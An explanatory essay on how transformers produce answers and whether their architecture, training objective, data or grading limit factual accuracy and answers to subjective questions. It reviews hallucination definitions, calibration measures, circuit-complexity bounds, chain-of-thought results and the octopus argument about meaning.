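# Transformers, factual truth and subjective questions: the limits claimed and the evidence

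## What is being asked, and how a transformer produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It has learned from an enormous body of writing which pieces of text tend to follow others. Companies have built assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

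People ask AI assistants all kinds of questions, and some of the answers are fluent, confident and wrong. Critics disagree about why. Some argue that the transformer itself cannot give reliable answers to questions of fact, or real answers to questions of taste and value. Others blame the training data, the way developers grade answers, or a shortage of suitable human examples. Judging between these explanations requires knowing roughly how a transformer works and what would count as a right answer.

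### One answer, step by step

Before a transformer processes a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", software cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The number is only a label, so the model uses it to look up the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training tends to give tokens with similar uses similar embeddings. At this stage the embedding doesn't depend on context, so "bank" has the same one whether it means a riverside or a place to keep money. A worked example in Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026) shows that when "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences get the same number and the same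 embedding.

Attention brings in the context. At each position the model multiplies the current list of numbers by three learned matrices, and so gets three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Comparing the query at one position with the key at another gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The model turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of the values:

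new information at position i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the length of the key, and j runs only over positions up to i, because a chat model works from left to right. In the Australia question, the weights at the last position might fall mostly on "capital" and "Australia". Each layer runs many such operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. Some end up tracking neighbouring tokens, and others track grammatical links such as that between a subject and its verb.

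A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It expands the position's list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the list again. According to Barolo, these networks hold about two-thirds of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Neither step wipes out what was there before. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes a whole layer as one sum, in which h is the running list of numbers at a position:

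h after the layer = h before it + attention update + feed-forward update

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stacks 126 such layers. After the last one, the model multiplies the final position's list by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities are the entire output of a forward pass. In a simplified example, they might be 80% for "Canberra" and 20% for "Sydney".

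The software around the network can always choose the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "Canberra" has a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20%, a random draw gives one user in five "Sydney". A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters by dividing the scores by a number before the software converts them to probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 changes the 80:20 split to 94:6, and a temperature of 2 changes it to 67:33.

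The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure until the model produces a token that marks the end. Any early mistake becomes part of the text used to compute later tokens. Every forward pass has the same number of layers, so a hard question gets no more computation per token than an easy one. A chain of thought, in which the model writes out working before its answer, partly overcomes this limit because each token of working adds another forward pass, and attention makes the earlier working available to later passes. The model can use tools in the same loop. For example, it writes a request for a web search, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text.

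### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, the network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens in real text, and a program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This reduces cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to trillions of tokens.

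Most companies publish little about this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released everything, including the data and the intermediate versions. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used another 100 billion, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a third used 50 to 100 billion more to prepare the models for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and everything afterwards took 9.

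Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning relies on a learned model of taste, which developers usually build from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the model of taste with a program, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with an answer key. No program can check an answer to a question about marriage, so a model's habits on such questions can have quite different origins from its habits on algebra problems.

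### Four places where a limit could lie

A false answer may come from the architecture, the training objective, the data or the grading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of each.

Their example of an architectural limit is the trigram model, which was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should continue with "his mind". Both end in the same two words, so a trigram model makes the same prediction for each and must be wrong at least half the time across the pair. More data would not help. Transformers do not have this limit, because attention reaches back to the pronoun. The architectural question is whether they have others.

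The training objective can cause errors even when the architecture is adequate and the data are clean. Pretraining rewards a model for closely matching the distribution of text. When a fact follows no pattern, such as an obscure person's birthday, a model that matches the distribution well may spread probability over plausible dates. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their analysis doesn't rely on any properties of transformers, so if it is right, a different architecture trained on the same objective would be prone to the same errors.

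Bad data lead to false answers because a model trained on a corpus full of conspiracy theories learns those theories. Grading matters because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention such as "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it, so developers who tune models to score well will end up with models that guess.

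Errors that look like defects of the transformer architecture, or of tokens, can depend on how the model was trained. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K, never as letters. DeepSeek-R1, also a transformer, counts reliably because its training taught it to write a chain of thought, in which it spells the word out before counting. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) likewise traces false statements to pretraining, post-training and the moment of use.

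### Three kinds of question

A factual question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", has an answer that one can check against the world or, in mathematics, by proof. That answer does not depend on what people believe.

An expert-judgement question has no answer key, but informed judges agree on it more than chance would produce. One example is "Which of these two summaries of a court ruling is better?" Experienced lawyers would agree that a summary that leaves out the verdict is a bad one, and they would agree on a good deal besides. A "correct" answer here is one in line with such judges, and their agreement with each other limits what anyone can measure. If two lawyers pick the same summary 80% of the time, a model that matches either of them 80% of the time has done as well as another lawyer would.

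This middle kind is often overlooked. In *Let's Be Objective about Large Language Models*, Saba contrasts tasks that have a decisive test with tasks like summarisation and translation between human languages, whose evaluation he calls "entirely subjective". His example of a decisive test is translating a program from Java to LISP and running both versions on the same inputs. But calling the other tasks entirely subjective goes too far, because some summaries are better than others even without a mechanical test.

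"Should I become a vegetarian?" is a contested question because people's answers depend on their tastes or values, and they may still disagree when they have all the facts. Disagreement alone does not make a question contested. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who label data also disagree because they misread the instructions or stop paying attention. Sometimes the question is ambiguous, and more context would settle it. The paper's example of a real difference in perspective is whether "I hate boomers" counts as hate speech, which readers disagree about even though the meaning is plain.

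No single verdict on a contested question can be correct in the way that "Canberra" is correct as the capital of Australia. An answer can still be judged by other standards, and Khurana and colleagues list three from earlier work: whether it reports how opinion divides, summarises the range of reasonable views, or adapts to the values of the person asking. These standards can favour different answers. For example, a fair survey of opinion on eating meat may be of little use to somebody who has already decided that animal suffering matters most and wants to know what that implies.

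Many real questions combine fact, expert judgement and personal preference. One example is "Is this drug worth taking?" How far the drug lowered the rate of heart attacks in trials is a matter of fact. It takes expert judgement to decide how much the trials tell us about an 80-year-old patient with weak kidneys. Whether a slightly smaller risk of a heart attack is worth daily nausea depends on how the patient feels about nausea and risk. A model could report the trial result correctly, misjudge how it applies to the patient, and present its own weighting of risk against nausea as medical fact. A single score for the whole answer would not show which of these parts were right or wrong.

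Questions with a subjective part are common. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and had a model sort them on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective. The model placed 44% in the two subjective levels. That figure covers expert judgement as well as contested matters, since "How should I architect this application?" counts as subjective, as does "Should I change careers?" Outright conflicts of value are much rarer. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) looked for them in 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Only a small share asked for personal advice, and 23 of those, about one in four, involved a conflict between important values. With so few cases, the true share of advice requests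 with such a conflict could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term was first used in machine translation for output unrelated to the source sentence, and summarisation researchers then extended it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true.

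An answer can be judged on factuality, which is agreement with the world, or on faithfulness, which is agreement with a text that the user or a search tool has supplied. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the text. Which standard should take priority depends on the task. A summary of the document should report 2001, preferably with a warning, but a user who wants to know when Google was founded needs 1998.

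Many papers make a similar division between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, but not all define the terms the same way. In the older sense, an extrinsic hallucination adds something that isn't in the source, and it may be true. Kalai and colleagues use the term for output that contradicts the training data or reality. A hallucination rate therefore means little without its definition, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Under any of these definitions, abstaining is not a hallucination and neither is preferring one poem to another, but making up a quotation to defend that preference is.

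### Measuring confidence

A model that errs is less dangerous if it signals which answers are doubtful. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three sources of confidence: token probabilities, a figure that the model states in words, and behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another. Token probabilities need particular care because the same claim can be worded in many ways, which share the probability among them. The probability that a model writes "Canberra" is therefore not the probability that Canberra is Australia's capital.

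Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets six right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping answers into bands by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. All ten answers fall in the same band, so ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Lower values are better on both measures.

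AUROC measures something else. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. In the example every pair is a tie, so it is 0.5, no better than a coin. Different confidences on the same ten answers change the picture:

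| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The model that always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. The model in the last row gives every true answer a higher confidence than every false one, so a user who discarded everything below 90% would be left with only true answers. Its calibration is still very poor, because its answers at 85% are never right. AUROC depends only on order, so adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged. ECE has a different weakness, since its value depends on where the bands fall. The 0.37 assumes that 85% and 95% lie in separate bands, and a single band from 80% to 100% would lower it to 0.31.

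Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, where people need the stated confidence to match how often the answers are correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models often state confidence on a distorted scale that still ranks their answers correctly. The Brier score reflects both the accuracy of the stated confidence and the ranking, but it cannot show which of the two caused a poor score, so *CALIBER* (2026) and others report all three measures.

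All of these measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. This is possible for factual questions, and for expert-judgement questions the judges' verdict can be used, though it may be noisy. Answers to contested questions can't be marked this way, and for these Khurana and colleagues use "calibrate" in another sense. If 30% of people hold a view, a model meant to describe opinion should give that view a weight of about 30%.

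## The case that the transformer's computation is too limited

A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, and no amount of training data can change that. Theorists have proved several comparable limits for transformers. Their results range from a bound on what one forward pass can compute to a theorem that every program of a very broad kind must answer some questions wrongly. The broader theorems are less specific to transformers.

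### One forward pass is a shallow circuit

Complexity theorists often describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take yes/no inputs and give one yes/no output. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, and a majority gate outputs yes if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output, so it counts the steps that must happen one after another.

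TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and each gate can take any number of inputs. A single gate can determine whether a million votes contain a majority in favour. Roughly, TC0 contains the problems that a huge crowd of simple workers could solve in a fixed number of rounds.

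Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. Each layer handles all positions at once, and a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic involved, such as multiplying numbers or averaging a long list of them. Because the number of layers is also fixed, the whole model is a circuit of fixed depth, even with 126 layers. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens that is about 20 bits, enough to identify any position. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so more precise arithmetic would not remove the limit.

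The problems that seem to lie outside TC0 are those in which each step needs the result of the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal's list includes solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and computing the permanent of a matrix. Most claims that transformers cannot solve these problems rest on an unproved conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that nobody knows whether TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, though theorists believe that it is. The claims also concern exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer could fail on those inputs and still solve every instance that anybody types.

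In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps small transformers could track before failing. Their task is equivalent to applying a list of rotations in order to an object with 60 possible orientations, then naming the final orientation. Theory predicts that a model answering in one pass will do no better than guessing on long lists. They trained the transformers with the correct running answer at every position, so a weak training signal could not explain a failure. A model with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

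Answering a factual question like "What is the capital of Australia?" takes one lookup, and a question that joins two facts takes two. If training can get an eight-layer network to follow about 110 dependent steps in one pass, a shortage of sequential steps is unlikely to be why a model with over a hundred layers gets a person's birthday wrong.

### Combining two facts in one layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) addresses hallucination directly. One example prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771, then asks for the birthday of Frédéric's father. The answer requires function composition, which means applying one function (father of) and then applying another (birthday of) to the result.

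A question about a grandparent is difficult for a single attention layer because it takes two lookups, and the layer has to do both at once. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n children, then the mother of each of n women, and ends by asking for the mother of John's mother. The first lookup finds that John's mother is Helen, and the second finds that Helen's mother is Ruth. The query at John's position can pick out the sentence about John, but that position does not yet hold any information about Helen. The layer would have to bring over a summary of the entire second list, because any entry could contain the answer.

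The proof works out how large that summary can be. Imagine that Faye holds the second list, Grace holds the first, and Xavier knows only the name "John" and has to give the answer. Attention computes a weighted average, so for each head Faye's sentences contribute just one partial sum of d numbers and one more number for their total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, Faye can send Xavier H(d + 1)p bits. There are nⁿ possible second lists, and telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits. The layer must therefore fail on some inputs whenever

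H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

because two different lists then produce the same message from Faye. The lists disagree about at least one woman, and if she is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which answer is right. For random lists, Peng and colleagues show that the error rate is at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R is the number of bits by which the message falls short.

A toy layer with 4 heads, d = 16 and 8-bit numbers can pass on 544 bits. A list of 50 people needs only 282 bits, so the theorem does not apply. A list of 100 needs 664, so the layer must be wrong at least 6% of the time. This minimum error rate rises towards one third as the list grows, but never exceeds it. A much bigger layer, with 96 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, can pass on 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies only when the list exceeds about 14,000 people.

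A second layer removes the difficulty. The first layer can copy "Helen" to John's position, and the second can then look up Helen. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a harder version for deeper models. They proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out a certain sequence of L dependent lookups in a prompt of n tokens if

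Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

With one more layer, even quite a small model can do the same task easily. The theorem shows that extra width is a poor substitute for depth, but the exponent shrinks so fast with depth that the bound rules out no model of practical size. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with a million-token prompt the right-hand side is about 1.06, while Hdp for the large layer above is nearly 200,000.

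Peng and colleagues also gave short puzzles to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard in January 2024. In one, Aya is the father of Bob, Charlie is the father of Cindy and Bob is the mother of Cindy, and the models were asked whether Aya has a grandchild. Only GPT-4 correctly answered yes. The puzzle involves four people and the models had many layers, so the theorem cannot explain the errors. Peng and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and acknowledge that their proof does not hold for more than one layer.

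Replacing attention doesn't necessarily avoid these limits. State-space models carry a fixed-size running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens, and *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar bound on composition for a single layer of such a model. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that the common versions, including Mamba, are also in TC0. Older recurrent networks, which update their state token by token, don't have this limit, and with one layer they easily learn to track successive reorderings of five objects. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes with parallelism. A network that processes all the tokens of a text at once is fast to train on huge amounts of data, but it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps per pass.

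### What a chain of thought adds

The bounds on one pass and one layer apply to a model that must answer immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, as chat assistants do. After a model writes "John's mother is Helen", the next pass only has to look up Helen. Chen and colleagues point out that even a one-layer transformer can complete their sequence of lookups if it writes down each result.

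How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out most of the scale below in a follow-up paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The last row comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Tokens of working for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC0 only |
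| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the rotation task |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can |

The proofs show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The text of the chain serves as memory, with each new token recording the symbol the machine wrote in one step and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the current place on the tape, the transformer uses attention to add up all the past moves, which gives the machine's position, and then to retrieve what the machine last wrote there.

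These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. The experiments by He and colleagues show how powerful a chain can be, and also that what a transformer has learned can fall short of what it could do. Small transformers trained to write out each intermediate orientation always named the final one correctly for lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the intermediate orientations with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

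The same task in ordinary language was much harder for Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. With its full chain of thought, it answered correctly 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without the chain, no Qwen3 model in the study scored above 3%. The models did just as badly without a chain on two easier versions of the task, which a single pass could in principle solve. The TC0 bound therefore cannot explain all their failures, and some must reflect what the models had learned.

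Models clearly relied on the chain of thought to solve competition mathematics problems. Removing it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination by 82 percentage points, and lowered the accuracy of four open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by between 52 and 60 points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by less than 5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer.

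The one-pass bound does constrain a system that has to reply at once. Jev, which He and colleagues mention, is a transformer introduced in September 2026 that returns probabilities over possible answers in one pass. It is intended for classification and routing, which need few dependent steps. When a chat assistant can write out its working, the bound limits each token but not the final answer. A longer chain has more places for mistakes, but whether errors build up has to be tested by experiment.

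### Tasks that need too many operations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) count total operations instead of sequential steps. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so a prompt of N tokens takes about N²·d operations regardless of its meaning, where d is the number of values representing each token. They measured a small Llama model that used 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem.

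They reason that nobody can complete a task in fewer steps than it requires, so a model must hallucinate when a prompt sets a task that needs more than about N²·d operations. They also count answers that are right by accident as hallucinations. Their theorem claims that the model must hallucinate on every task that needs a number of operations growing at least as fast as n³, where n is some quantity in the prompt that is smaller than N.

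The premise is sound, but Sikka and Sikka apply it to the wrong quantity. They themselves describe N²·d as the number of operations needed to produce one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working performs at least 10,000 times as many.

One of their own examples needs fewer operations than are available for a single token. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or one million for n = 100. The two matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million, even before multiplying by d. A model might still get the product wrong for other reasons.

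Another of Sikka and Sikka's examples is to list every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of two. There are 2ᵏ such strings, or about 10³⁰ for k = 100, which is more than any computer could print. The task therefore can't reveal a weakness specific to transformers. It doesn't force a false statement either, since a model can reply that the list is too long. Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to counting the strings, but the answer is just 2ᵏ, which is easy to compute with k doublings.

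They also argue that AI agents cannot check each other's work, because checking is often harder than doing the work. In their example, the travelling salesperson problem, an agent that tries every alternative has to examine about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. This figure applies only because they rule out cleverer methods. Dynamic programming, a textbook technique that reuses the solutions of smaller problems, solves a 20-city case exactly in roughly 400 million steps, and an agent can write and run such a program. Other claims are easy to check even without a clever method. For example, an agent can confirm that a 20-city route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up its 20 distances.

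He and colleagues give a more careful account of what a model can verify. A checker that reads a chain of thought in one pass can confirm it if each step follows from a few earlier ones by a shallow computation. In the rotation task, for example, each orientation follows from the previous one and the next rotation. If the chain contains only the final answer, the checker can verify it only if it could have solved the problem itself in one pass. A model may therefore be able to check a detailed solution but not an answer given without its steps.

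Sikka and Sikka suspect that their argument also applies to reasoning models, though they offer this as intuition and leave rigorous analysis for later work. One of their reasons is that the model still produces each token with the same limited operation, but this overlooks what a model can compute over many tokens. Their other reason is that developers allow far too few tokens for many complex tasks. That is true of tasks that need exponentially growing amounts of computation, but those tasks also require too much computation for conventional software.

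### Calculating and proving

Merrill and Sabharwal list the permanent of a matrix among the things a transformer cannot compute in one forward pass, but a model that writes out its working may still be able to reason about it.

To calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers, one finds every way to choose one entry from each row and each column, multiplies the entries in each choice, and adds the products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ products to add.

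On standard assumptions, a transformer cannot compute the permanent of a large matrix in one forward pass. This limit would not stop a model from proving a theorem about permanents, because proving a theorem about them is different from calculating them, and a long proof takes many forward passes. A limit on one pass is therefore weak evidence about what a whole system can prove.

If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check whether each step follows from earlier ones. Checking a proof is usually far less work than finding it, whereas Sikka and Sikka's argument depends on cases where checking is harder than finding the answer. But most factual questions have no equivalent of Lean. No program can deduce an obscure person's birthday, so a model's success in mathematics does not show how often it will make up a birthday.

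### A question for every model to get wrong

The most general argument does not depend on how a model works. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as any program that takes a question and returns an answer. It then uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor invented to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Imagine an endless table with one row for each model and one column for each question. Every stage of a model's training gets a row of its own. All existing language models run in polynomial time, and it is possible to list all programs of that kind, so the table has a row for each of them. Now define a function f that gives the "true" answer to each question. For question 0, f gives something different from model 0's answer. For question 1 it differs from model 1's answer, and so on down the diagonal:

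| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Truth" f | no | yes | no |

The function f defines the correct answers so that f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i, where sᵢ is question i and hᵢ is model i, so each model is wrong about at least one question. A computer can calculate f by running model i on question i and changing the answer.

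Xu and colleagues strengthen the result by letting answers be any text and defining the correct answer to question i, f(sᵢ), to differ from the answers of models 0 through i. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later question. Every model in this invented world is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that assign probabilities to answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also extends it, concluding that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

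The proof is valid, but it is no reason to distrust transformers in particular, because it applies equally to state-space models and to any conventional program that answers questions within the same limits. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* illustrates the idea with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. A person asked for a sentence that they cannot produce would fail too.

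The function f is also an odd way to represent the truth. Xu and colleagues construct it from the models' answers so as to contradict them, but a fact such as the capital of Australia doesn't depend on what any model answers. They have proved that no model can be right in every conceivable world, while a factual assistant has to be right only about the actual one. To apply their proof to the actual world, they assert that their formal world is part of it. This is most convincing for certain mathematical problems that no program can always decide, such as whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, and much less convincing for geography.

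*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that real questions and answers have limited length, so there are only finitely many and no model can make infinitely many errors. The paper still considers hallucination inevitable, because a model has to generalise from what it has seen to new cases and nothing guarantees that it will do so correctly.

Even if a model gets infinitely many questions wrong, its errors could be extremely rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, yet a user encounters one only about once in a million questions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, with enough correct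 training data, some training method can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the truth is. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result, which concerns how many questions a model gets wrong rather than how often those questions come up.

The theorem does not offer a practical way to build a reliable model, because the method in its proof memorises every question and answer. The amount of data this method needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 30-character alphabet, it would need more than 10²⁹ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without making assumptions about what the truth is like. They conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the training method, not diagonalisation. Kalai and colleagues also base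 their statistical argument on facts that follow no pattern.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that a model can say "I don't know" any number of times. They claim that once it answers a question outside its training data, that answer is false in some possible world. This is true of any person or system that answers, and the answer may still be true in our world. They also state that their theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from other sources, such as a search engine or a database. Many assistants now use such sources.

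### Who holds the position in 2026

Some researchers still firmly defend the one-pass bound. In September 2026, He and colleagues argued that no transformer, however it is trained, can solve tasks with enough dependent steps without a chain of thought. In a survey that August, Kolaitis and Sengupta also placed transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. Both papers treat the chain of thought as a way past the bound, and neither concludes that transformers can't answer factual questions reliably. The sweeping claims come from Xu and colleagues (2024), Sikka and Sikka (2025), and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

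None of these theorems applies to contested questions, because each compares a model's output with a function that defines the right answer, and no such function exists for "Should I become a vegetarian?" Xu and colleagues say that decisions about human life call for empathy and ethical judgement, which they think may be impossible to compute, but they offer no proof of this, and it does not follow from their diagonal argument.

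## The case that a model of text has neither access to facts nor a standpoint

Some critics object to what language models learn from, not to how much they can compute. A model trained on text has processed the word "coconut" many thousands of times without contact with a coconut. They conclude that the model's words are not about anything, that nothing ties its statements to the truth, or that it has no point of view from which to call anything good or beautiful. The objection applies to any system that learns by predicting text, so replacing the transformer with a state-space model would not answer it.

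### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

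The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here. The earlier replies worked only because A read a meaning into them, as people do with any English sentence.

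The argument behind the story runs as follows:

- A language model's training data contain only form, such as marks on a page or tokens.
- Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to do, such as getting somebody to open a window.
- Data that contain only expressions do not carry enough information to learn which intention goes with which expression.
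- So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and a sensitive enough test will expose it.

To argue that form carries too little information, they give the example of a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program's inputs and outputs. They say such a model could not learn what running a program does. They concede that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, but think a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise them. Ordinary text contains similar pairs, such as lists of cities with their coordinates. It is hard to determine by argument alone how much a learner can recover from them.

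Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They prompted it five times with "Three plus five equals" and never got eight. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum, but that prediction was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that models trained only on text can solve simple maths problems, and that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

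A defender can reply that a model may give the right answer without grasping its meaning. Bender and Koller themselves write that if models that had never seen paired translations became as accurate as models trained on them, one might conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But if every success can be explained this way, the claim about meaning no longer predicts any errors a model will make.

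### How much of meaning lies between words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" isn't tied to the stamps anyone has seen. People would still recognise a stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, because somebody pays for it to have a letter delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, here "payment", "letter" and "delivery". The octopus may therefore know a good deal about coconuts without knowing what one looks like.

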